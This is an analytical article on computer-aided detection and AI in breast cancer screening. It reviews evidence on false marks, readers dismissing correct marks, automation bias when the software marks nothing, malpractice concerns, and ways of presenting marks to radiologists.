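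Nobody has shown that CAD had no effect on finding cancer, and Nishikawa and Levman are right that studies like Fenton's could miss some benefit. The matched studies suggest a gain of about 10%, but they probably overstate it, and Cole's readers barely responded to CAD. For a radiologist reading alone, a gain between zero and 5% seems most likely, perhaps mostly in DCIS and slow-growing cancers. That is far below the improvement the FDA announced in 1998, from 80 to almost 88 cancers in 100.

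CAD was most promising as a replacement for the second reader where two people already read every mammogram. CADET II supports this use for experienced readers of film mammograms, although CAD led to five more recalls per 1,000 women. The trial did not test the usual American use of CAD, in which a single radiologist reads with it instead of alone.

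## Why did correct marks add so little and false marks cost so much?

Most of the cancers that CAD marked were ones the radiologist had already found. When CAD marked a cancer the radiologist had missed, the radiologist usually looked at the spot and dismissed it. False marks were so common that radiologists had to reject nearly all marks to keep recalls at a tolerable level, and a missed cancer tends to look much like the normal tissue that CAD marks by mistake.

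### One useful mark among thousands

Lehman and colleagues worked through the most optimistic case, in which CAD increases the number of cancers found by 20%. Unaided radiologists find four or five cancers among 1,000 women, so CAD adds one. The software also makes between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks among the same women. Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?* reports similar figures from Robert Nishikawa, with four cancers per 1,000 women, one of them missed, and about 2,000 false marks. Even one missed cancer per 1,000 women may be an overestimate, since Nishikawa, in the 2011 Berlin talk that AuntMinnie covered, put the number that CAD could affect at "probably less than one in 1,000".

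The radiologists in Fenton's 2007 study had read an average of 821 mammograms each with CAD. At two to four false marks per examination, a radiologist who had read that many would have seen between 1,600 and 3,300 false marks. If radiologists miss one cancer per 1,000 women and the software marks all the missed cancers, the same radiologist has a 44% chance of never having seen a mark on a cancer they had missed.

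Ordinary reading leads to roughly 20 recalls per cancer. To match that rate, a radiologist using CAD would have to dismiss 99% of 2,000 false marks, or 99.5% of 4,000, and still act on the one useful mark.

### Readers dismissed most of the correct marks

In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) had eight radiologists read 300 film examinations, including 66 in which a radiologist had missed a cancer in the clinic. The software's marks raised the readers' sensitivity by 9.9% and their recall rate by 12.1%, both in relative terms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, which covered an early presentation of the study, gives the underlying figures: sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, and recalls among the 234 women without cancer rose from 76 to 85. Readers ignored 71% of the software's correct marks on cancers they had missed.

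In the formula from the first section, *a* was therefore 29%. The rise in sensitivity from 58% to 64% implies that the software marked about half of the cancers the readers had missed. If the readers had acted on every correct mark, sensitivity would have reached almost 80%.

The Italian study of 19 radiologists, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, points to a similar figure for different software. Its test set included 11 cancers that were clearly visible on mammograms a radiologist had cleared. The software marked ten of them. Readers recognised these cancers in 50.2% of readings without marks and 62.6% with them, so they acted on only 25% to 30% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed. The share was at most about 8% for Elodia Cole's readers of digital mammograms, described in the previous section.

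A simple model shows how rejecting false marks leads to rejecting correct ones. In it, a reader gives each marked spot a suspicion score, and the scores of false marks and of correct marks on missed cancers follow two bell curves of equal width. In Nishikawa's experiment, about 470 false marks on healthy women led to nine extra recalls, so readers accepted roughly 2% of false marks, compared with 29% of correct ones. That puts the averages of the two curves 1.5 standard deviations apart. The table applies this gap to 1,000 women with 2,000 false marks and one missed cancer, which the software has marked, assuming that each accepted false mark leads to one extra recall.

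| False marks dismissed | Chance of acting on the correct mark | Extra recalls | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 200 | 340 |
| 98% | 29% | 40 | 140 |
| 99% | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 6% | 2 | 36 |

A reader strict enough to cause only 20 extra recalls will dismiss the missed cancer four times out of five. Real suspicion scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are only a guide, but they fit the large studies well. The 98% row is close to Fenton's 2007 estimate of 31 extra recalls and 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women. At 99.9%, CAD would change so little that a study like Lehman's could not detect it.

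Readers dismissed some correct marks more readily than others. A real lump should usually show up in both views of the breast, while overlapping normal tissue may look like a lump in only one. Nishikawa's readers were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one. Rejecting marks that appear in only one view is a sensible way to weed out false ones, but it also leads readers to dismiss some cancers. Diagnostic Imaging describes a study by Stamatia Destounis in which 65% of masses had a mark in only one view.

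Radiologists also distrusted CAD because it didn't mark some places that looked suspicious to them. Yeager reports that, according to Nishikawa, developers design the software to mark cancers, so it should not mark harmless spots that only look suspicious. A radiologist who sees no mark on such a spot may conclude that the software misses things. Marking more of these spots might increase trust, but it would also add false marks.

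### Overlooked or misjudged

A mark can draw a reader's eye to a cancer they overlooked. It is much less help to a reader who saw the cancer and thought it was harmless, because they look again at the same image with no new information about the spot.

Researchers have used eye tracking to separate these errors. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine studied radiologists who were looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays. They sorted the missed nodules by where the radiologist's gaze had rested:

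| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never rested on or near the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | Rested there for less than 0.6 seconds | about 25% |
| Decision | Rested there for longer | about 45% |

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers have traditionally thought that search, recognition and decision errors are about equally common, including in breast imaging. CAD can correct search errors. It may also correct some recognition errors by bringing the reader back for a longer look. Decision errors are the hardest for it to correct, since the reader has already examined the spot.

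The FDA's 1998 estimate assumed that half of all missed cancers were search errors, or simple oversights. If only a third are, and the software marks 85% of those, perfect use of the marks would raise the number of cancers found from 80 in 100 to about 86, instead of 88.

The evidence from mammography itself on the mix of errors is weaker. In *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014), about 700 British readers judged each of three sets of difficult cases. They reported 11.45% of the cancers as normal and another 4.12% as benign. Readers who called a cancer benign had presumably seen it, so at least a quarter of the misses were errors of judgement. The rest could include both cancers that readers didn't notice and cancers that they looked at and took for normal tissue.

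Robyn Birdwell's study of missed cancers also found causes other than oversight. AuntMinnie reports that the experts who reviewed the films judged that 31% of the missed calcifications had simply been overlooked. For missed masses, the most common explanations were a distracting lesion elsewhere (43%) and a position at the edge of the film or tissue (42%). The experts knew where each cancer was, so their explanations are educated guesses.

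A 2026 eye-tracking study of newer AI, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), found that correct prompts did not change where readers looked or for how long. Perhaps the readers were already looking at those cancers without help.

Many cancers are also invisible on the screening mammogram, so neither a reader nor a program can find them. *Comparison of standard and double reading* cites an estimate that 62% of interval cancers are invisible on the previous mammogram. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that only 16% to 27% show any sign there. After allowing for invisible cancers, the Italian researchers estimated that CAD would raise the sensitivity of Florence's screening programme by only 0.9 percentage points, from about 75%. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, that is one extra cancer detected for about every 22,000 women screened.

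To correct errors of judgement, software has to give the reader information about the spot. Nishikawa suggested in 2006 that CAD would help more if it gave a likelihood of malignancy. Later ideas included colour-coding the marks by probability and showing the software's assessment only when the reader clicked on a doubtful area. These changes would have made CAD partly a diagnostic aid, although its makers told radiologists that it was not one.

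### Recalling more women without seeing better

A radiologist can find more cancers by distinguishing cancer from normal tissue more accurately, or by recalling women on weaker suspicion, which also adds false alarms.

The Italian study is a good example of the difference. With marks, its readers identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. A standard measure of discrimination, called *d′* (d-prime), combines the two rates:

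*d′* = z(sensitivity) − z(share of healthy women recalled)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A score of 0 means guessing, and lowering the threshold doesn't change the score. The Italian readers scored 0.49 without marks and 0.51 with them, so their discrimination was practically the same. The formula predicts that if they had used no software and lowered their threshold enough to recall 23.9% of healthy women, they would have identified 41.6% of the cancers.

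Recalling women at random could have produced more than half of the gain in correct recalls. After seeing the marks, the readers switched from "clear" to "recall" in 8.4% of the readings of healthy women that they had first cleared. Switching the same share of the cleared cancer readings at random would have added 34 correct recalls, compared with the 58 that the readers added. The software had marked something on 82% of the mammograms without cancer, so the presence of a mark was a poor guide to which women to recall.

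The study's design made a lower threshold for recall almost inevitable, because the researchers counted only changes from "clear" to "recall". They assumed that CAD should never cancel a recall. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the marks, since the second reading took place one or two weeks after the first and radiologists don't always judge the same film the same way twice.

Other experiments also found little sign that CAD improved discrimination. Nishikawa and colleagues used a measure similar to the AUC that also required readers to locate the cancer. It rose from 0.641 to 0.659 with CAD, which was not quite statistically significant. Patient Care describes a test by Stephen Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. Because the readings were separate, CAD could lower the score as well as raise it. Sensitivity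 for cancers that appeared within a year was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it.

A lower threshold can be worthwhile where radiologists recall very few women, but a clinic can achieve that without software by asking its radiologists to recall more. American radiologists already recalled about one woman in ten. If the reader in the first section's example changed decisions as often as the Italian readers did, the 1,000 women would have about 75 more false alarms, and the reader would have a 15% chance of finding the one missed cancer. Readers probably recall more freely in a test than in a clinic, so the real number of false alarms would probably be smaller.

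### Why the extra cancers were mostly DCIS

CAD was best at detecting calcifications, the main sign of DCIS. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* reports that older CAD systems had a sensitivity of 80% to 100% for calcifications. In Destounis's study of 202 lesions, CAD marked 90% of calcifications, 61% of masses and 44% of architectural distortions.

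CAD marked a larger share of calcifications than of masses, and readers probably also took its marks on calcifications more seriously, which made a recall more likely. The software marked 75% of the calcifications in both views, and readers were less likely to dismiss marks that appeared in both. Readers can often dismiss a marked mass as overlapping normal tissue, but calcium specks are clearly present, and telling harmless ones from dangerous ones may take magnified views or a biopsy.

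This would explain why Lehman's group found more DCIS with CAD but no increase in invasive cancers. It would also explain some of the false alarms, because benign calcifications are common too.

John Keen, the Chicago radiologist who later surveyed clinics about CAD, asked in 2006 whether the software was "an expensive magnifying glass to identify DCIS". He estimated, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that CAD cost $1 million per life saved at a woman's first mammogram and $1.6 million at later ones, but $6 million per life saved by detecting additional invasive cancers. He assumed that radiologists already found 89% of cancers. Critics objected that this figure was too high and left CAD too little to add.

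### Did fear of lawsuits raise recalls?

A radiologist has reason to worry about dismissing a mark, because if cancer later appears at that spot, a jury may see the mark as a warning the radiologist ignored. An unnecessary recall seems much less likely to end in court.

In an online survey of radiologists reported in *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013), 82.2% of respondents feared that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. But the survey had only 45 responses, and people with strong views on CAD may have been more likely to answer.

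The best-known evidence that legal fears affect recalls is a 2005 survey of 124 radiologists by Joann Elmore and colleagues. Of these radiologists, 72.4% said that concern about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended further imaging, and 58.5% said the same about biopsies, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005).

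Elmore's group compared these answers with the radiologists' actual recall rates and found "no direct association", according to AuntMinnie. Radiologists who had faced malpractice claims unrelated to mammography even had a lower recall rate (8.9%) than those who had never faced a claim (11.2%). The group suggested that radiologists may overestimate the effect of malpractice on their work, or that all of them practise defensively whether or not they have been sued. If they all do, comparing worried radiologists with calmer ones would not reveal it. The survey was about malpractice in general and did not test the effect of CAD marks.

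Court records from the period give little support to the fear. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist and expert witness, told a conference in 2005 that no such malpractice case had been won or lost on CAD records, AuntMinnie reported. AuntMinnie did find one case involving CAD, but the defence had used it. Michael Ulissey, co-author of the Texas study, ran a patient's 1998 mammogram through the software for the trial and testified that it marked nothing. The jury found for the radiologist, and the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the use of the testimony in *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (2004).

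A study that year in *Radiology*, covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care*, concluded that experienced radiologists do not breach the standard of care by ignoring marks on areas they judge normal or benign. But Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who had studied the question, told AuntMinnie that if cancer develops at a marked spot, "a jury will assume the radiologist erred in judgment".

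A later experiment, reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), supports Berlin's view. Researchers presented more than 1,300 people with a hypothetical malpractice case, and participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, telling participants the AI's error rates reduced the effect. The legal risk is therefore plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether it leads radiologists to recall more women.

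Recalls also rose in experiments where nobody could sue, which is the strongest reason to doubt that lawsuits were the main cause. With CAD, Nishikawa's readers recalled 12.1% more women, almost the same as the 12.4% rise Nishikawa calculated from matched studies in clinics. The Italian readers' recalls rose even more. Fear of lawsuits may have added to the increase in American clinics, but the marks could produce an increase of that size without it.

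Fear of lawsuits had a clearer effect on record-keeping. In Mezrich and Siegel's survey, 71.1% of respondents rarely or never archived the marks with the images. Diagnostic Imaging's *The State of CAD for Mammography* reports that they believed discarding the marks would make lawsuits less likely, although Siegel warned that a jury might assume the worst about missing records. Discarding the marks also made it harder for radiologists to learn from them. Nishikawa wanted clinics to check which of their missed cancers the software had marked, so that radiologists would see that some marks they had ignored were right.

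## Does a human reader catch what the software misses?

Readers catch some of the cancers that software misses, but fewer than a simple calculation suggests. The cancers the software misses tend to be hard for people to detect too. In several experiments, readers also found fewer of these cancers with the software than without it.

### What independence would predict

Suppose a reader misses 20% of cancers and the software fails to mark 10%. If their errors are independent, the software is no more likely to fail on a cancer the reader missed than on any other. Together they would miss 10% of that 20%, or 2% of all cancers. A reader who acts on every correct mark would find 98% of cancers instead of 80%.

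*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) gives two counts of the cancers that the software marked correctly in the British trial of the ImageChecker with 50 readers, 41 and 45 out of 60, or 68% and 75%. If the software's errors were independent of the readers' errors, it would also have marked 68% to 75% of the cancers that readers missed on their own. It marked only 42% of them (see the first section).

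The table shows how the expected benefit shrinks as more realistic assumptions replace independence.

| Readers in the British trial | Share of cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Without CAD | 25% |
| With CAD, if errors were independent and readers acted on every correct mark | 6% to 8% |
| With CAD, given the actual overlap in errors, if readers acted on every correct mark | 14% |
| With CAD, given the actual overlap, if readers acted on 29% of correct marks | 22% |
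| With CAD, as measured | 24% |

The 29% comes from Robert Nishikawa's experiment in the previous section. The remaining gap, between 22% and 24%, could easily be due to chance or to a difference between Nishikawa's readers and the British ones. But its direction is consistent with CAD also leading readers to miss some cancers they would have found alone.

### The same cancers are hard for both

Povyakalo's team sorted the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed them without CAD. At least half of the readers had missed each of the 15 hardest cancers. The software marked 82% of the 45 easier cancers and 27% of the 15 hard ones. The six best readers found 92% of the easier cancers and 40% of the hard ones.

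Engineers who build backup systems know this problem well. A backup is most valuable when it fails on different occasions from the main system, and two systems that both struggle with the same inputs give less protection than their separate failure rates suggest. In general:

share of cancers that both miss = (reader's miss rate × software's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the reader's and the software's miss rates rise and fall together from one cancer to the next. It is zero if a cancer's difficulty for the reader is unrelated to its difficulty for the software.

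In the British trial, the other 44 readers missed 10% of the easier cancers and 71% of the hard ones, while the software missed 18% and 73%. If their errors were independent within each group, a reader and the software would both miss about 2% of the easier cancers and 52% of the hard ones, or 14% of all 60 cancers. That matches the overlap in the table, so the division into easier and hard cancers is enough to explain it.

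Other test sets show the same overlap. In Stephen Taplin's experiment with 19 radiologists, described in the previous section, radiologists reading without CAD found 82.7% of the cancers that the software would mark and 37.4% of those it would not, according to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. Some overlap is unavoidable because the reader and the software work from the same image, and engineers based many of the software's features on what radiologists already looked for.

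A manufacturer's figure for the share of all cancers its software marks is a poor guide to how much the software can help. The share it marks among cancers that readers miss is more informative. A product that marks fewer cancers overall could be more useful if it marks more of the ones readers miss.

Readers and software may also agree on false alarms. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found a strong association between CAD marks and recalls among 861 healthy women as well as among 315 women with cancer. But the readers could see the marks, so part of the association may come from CAD influencing their decisions.

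### When the software marks nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of one's own judgement. Psychologists have studied it in simulated aviation tasks, where people failed to respond to a problem because an automated aid had not reported it.

Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues at City University in London came across the same pattern in mammography by accident. They wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong when CAD does, but the British trial contained too few CAD failures. For their follow-up, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new examinations, 30 of them from women with cancer. They chose the cases so that the software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking nothing on nine of these examinations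 and only the wrong places on 11.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the earlier trial read the new set with CAD and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, Alberdi's team then gave the same set, without the CAD marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
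| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The differences for the two groups of cancers that the software missed were statistically significant. The difference for correctly marked cancers was not.

Six senior readers re-examined the cancers knowing where each one was, and Alberdi's team concluded from their ratings that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. Among the remaining cancers that the software had not marked, sensitivity was 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

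The study has two main weaknesses. Alberdi's team did not assign readers to the two groups at random, since they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Also, half the women in the set had cancer and the software failed on two-thirds of the cancers, which is very unlike ordinary screening. Both groups read the same cases, so this mix can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, but it may have changed the size of the effect.

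The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. On the bell-curve scale used for *d′* in the previous section, the fall from 90% to 81% on correctly marked cancers is 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift would lower recall of the unmarked cancers from 46% to 31%, but the readers with CAD recalled only 21%. On this estimate, about 15 points of the 25-point drop are due to a general reluctance to recall and about 10 to the missing marks. The split is very uncertain because there were only 10 cancers in one group and nine in the other. The missing marks probably did affect readers, but by less than the full 25 points.

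Readers did not seem to notice how badly the software performed. Only ten of the 20 completed a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those ten thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. In a clinic, too, a reader who clears a woman with cancer because the software marked nothing gets no immediate sign of the mistake.

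It is reasonable for a reader to feel reassured when the software marks nothing. At the ImageChecker's intermediate setting, 35% of healthy women's examinations had no marks, while the software failed to mark 9% of cancers. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, the absence of marks lowers a woman's chance of having it from 1 in 200 to less than 1 in 750. Alberdi and colleagues found signs in the original trial that this reassurance was useful, since readers using CAD moved closer to the right answer on healthy women they had been unsure about. But when the software misses a cancer, only the reader can catch it, and the absence of marks makes the reader less suspicious.

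Alberdi's team suggested two ways the absence of marks could lead to missed cancers. A reader may search less thoroughly when there are no marks, or may find the cancer, be unsure about it, and take the lack of a mark as a reason to call it harmless. In the second case the reader is using CAD for diagnosis, which its makers told radiologists not to do.

### The same readers with and without marks

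Taplin's experiment avoids the problem of comparing different groups, because each radiologist read every mammogram both with and without CAD. For cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year, the results were:

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers that the software did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |

Patient Care reports a similar pattern for cancers diagnosed in the second year. The effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked cancers in both periods. Taplin concluded that "it is hard to ignore the technology". The loss on unmarked cancers was 7 points, compared with 25 points in the London comparison. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the effect of older CAD.

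The London team later returned to the British trial in *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) and worked out from the readers' paper reports which spots on the mammograms had worried the readers. They left out 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both times, and one with missing records. The other 45 cancers had 82 visible signs, of which the software had correctly marked 48.

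With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a sign as suspicious if the software had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. The two effects cancel out almost exactly when averaged over all 82 signs. The trial's finding of no overall change therefore does not mean that readers ignored the marks.

The paper reports also showed that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with these cancers were for the wrong spot. Most studies would count such a recall as a success, although the reader had not recognised the cancer. There were as many of these recalls with CAD as without it, so they don't explain why marks and missing marks had opposite effects.

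Povyakalo and colleagues examined whether CAD affected strong and weak readers differently. They measured a reader's ability as sensitivity minus the share of healthy women recalled, both without CAD. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 hard cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

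The second result is striking but fragile. It comes from 89 readings, of which the six readers got 36 right without CAD and about 13 fewer with it. Povyakalo's team also chose the cutoffs for grouping readers and cancers after looking at the data. People picked for doing unusually well on one test also tend to do less well on the next, with or without software. The team thought this effect was unlikely to matter much, because a reader's overall ability was only weakly related to sensitivity.

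Alberdi's 2008 analysis guarded against this by averaging each reader's ability over both conditions. It still found that the best 10% to 20% of readers did worse with CAD, even on some cancers that the software had marked correctly. These readers may have learned to distrust the marks, so a mark on a doubtful spot made it look more like a false alarm. The evidence that CAD harmed the best readers is suggestive at most. Taplin's study of radiologists and the British trial together give stronger evidence that a missing mark makes readers more likely to overlook a cancer.

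### Does newer AI have the same effect?

Newer AI often does more than mark a region. It may score the region for suspicion or recommend a category on BI-RADS, the standard American scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when such a recommendation is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

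| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice. The experiment also compared different mammograms, not the same mammograms with and without a suggestion. A wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a wrong recall decision.

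A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan used the output of a real AI system and tested a possible remedy. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. In some cases the radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, and in others they saw it afterwards. The table shows how often they followed the altered advice, using figures from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

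| | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown before the radiologist decided | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Advice shown after the radiologist decided | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heatmaps seem to have helped, but they always came in the last round. By then the radiologists had seen the same examinations twice and had more experience with the AI, which may account for some of the improvement. The 30% error rate was also far higher than a clinical product should have. In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software responded but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

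The closest modern counterpart to the London experiment is a British eye-tracking study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026). Ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with an AI product from the company Lunit. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

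On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. But for the 14 women whose images the AI falsely marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of these women when reading without AI and eight or nine when reading with it.

Older CAD tended to increase false alarms, so the improvement on falsely marked women is surprising. Low scores may explain it, by reassuring readers in a way that ordinary CAD marks could not. The product marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers could see the scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall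 without AI, and only two did with it.

The two rounds were in a fixed order, so readers may simply have been more reluctant to recall women in the second. That would also explain why they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Recall fell by about 0.5 standard deviations on the bell-curve scale for the falsely marked healthy women and by about 0.8 for the missed cancers. A uniform change in threshold would explain much of the drop in cancer detection but not all of it. With only 14 cases in each group, though, the difference between 0.5 and 0.8 is uncertain.

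The eye-tracking results show a smaller change in the same direction. On cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's team attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a 6% fall in the rate of pauses seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may also have looked at some of these cancers and judged them less suspicious because the AI had not marked them, as Alberdi's team had suggested for CAD.

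The readers had little previous experience with AI, so the study can't show what happens once they know a product well. They might learn which cancers it tends to miss, or they might come to trust it more. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worried that readers who trust an AI because it has performed well might not notice if its performance dropped after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

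Not every study finds that AI makes readers less critical. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that with AI, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but could be harmful if the cancer is somewhere else.

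People can also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person), because the AI produced more false alarms. Since false alarms were the AI's main weakness, many of the errors that second readers corrected were probably wrong recalls. Taib's readers were also better at rejecting false marks, which gave them a particular place to check, than at finding cancers that the AI had not marked.

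### How much must readers gain elsewhere?

Software that lowers sensitivity on the cancers it misses can still do good overall if it helps readers find enough of the others. Let *u* be the share of cancers that the software misses and *L* the percentage points of sensitivity that readers lose on them. To break even, readers must gain the following number of points on the remaining cancers:

required gain = *L* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

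If software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, the 32-point loss that Taib's team measured would mean that readers find 32 fewer of those 100. To make up for this, they would need to find 32 more of the other 900, a gain of 3.6 points. The table compares this with the 7.3-point loss in Taplin's experiment.

| Cancers the software misses | Gain needed after a 7.3-point loss | Gain needed after a 32-point loss |
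|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 40% | 4.9 points | 21.3 points |

Taplin's averages imply that the software left about 40% of the cancers unmarked. To offset their drop in sensitivity on those cancers, the radiologists would have needed to gain about five percentage points on the marked ones, but they gained 0.4. A gain that small would have offset the drop only if the software had left no more than about 5% of cancers unmarked.

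Whether a gain of 3.6 points is realistic depends on how often readers act on correct marks. Suppose an unaided reader finds 800 of the 1,000 cancers, including 71 of the 100 that the software misses. The reader has missed 171 cancers that the software marks, and must act on 32 of those marks, or 19%, to break even. Nishikawa's readers acted on 29%, a rate at which the reader would find about 18 more cancers per 1,000 than without the software. Elodia Cole's readers, described earlier, acted on at most 8%. At 8%, the reader would find about 18 fewer.

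Better software reduces the possible harm even if readers rely on it completely. If the software misses only 5% of cancers and readers find none of those, their detection rate for that 5% falls by 71 points, but a gain of 3.7 points on the other 95% would make up for it. They would need almost the same gain if the software missed 10% of cancers and their detection rate for those fell by 32 points.

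The 32-point loss is a poor estimate of what would happen in a clinic because it comes from 14 selected cancers and includes any effect of the fixed order. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and treats all cancers as equally important. It is most useful for showing what a study needs to report. Overall sensitivity combines the gain and the loss, so researchers have to report results separately for cancers the software marks and those it misses. Test sets also need realistic proportions of the two. Taib's AI missed 35% of the cancers in the set, which would raise the required gain to 17 points.

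### Reading first, marks on request and warnings

The simplest protection is for readers to finish their own reading before they look at the marks. CAD's label required this, and Pesapane calls it "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. Alberdi's readers were given the same instruction in training for the earlier trial, yet the absence of a mark seems to have influenced them. The procedure did little to enforce the instruction, since the sheet where they recorded their findings already showed the marks.

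Experiments disagree about how much it helps to show readers the software's marks only after they have examined the image. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Melina Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks were delayed in this way. In Pesapane's experiment the order made almost no difference. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding and 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Those radiologists could change their decisions freely, but under CAD's label, readers could not cancel a recall on the grounds that the software had marked nothing. A clinic could enforce that rule by recording the reader's first decision. But the rule can't prevent readers from searching less carefully because they expect the software to help.

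Another approach is to hide the marks unless the reader asks for them. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, four screening radiologists and five other trained readers used a workstation that showed no marks at first. When a reader clicked on a spot, the software showed any finding it had there, with a suspicion score. They read mammograms from 80 healthy women and 40 women with cancers that radiologists had originally missed. With false alarms held below 10%, average sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8%. The software was a version of the ImageChecker rather than a new detection method, so the improvement came from how readers used it.

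Showing marks only on request also spared readers many distractions. On average, they never clicked on about half of the software's false findings, but they missed only 12% of its correct ones. The method is meant to correct errors of judgement, and it can't draw attention to a cancer that the reader has overlooked. It may not prevent false reassurance either, because a reader who clicks on a real cancer and sees no finding could still decide that the spot is harmless.

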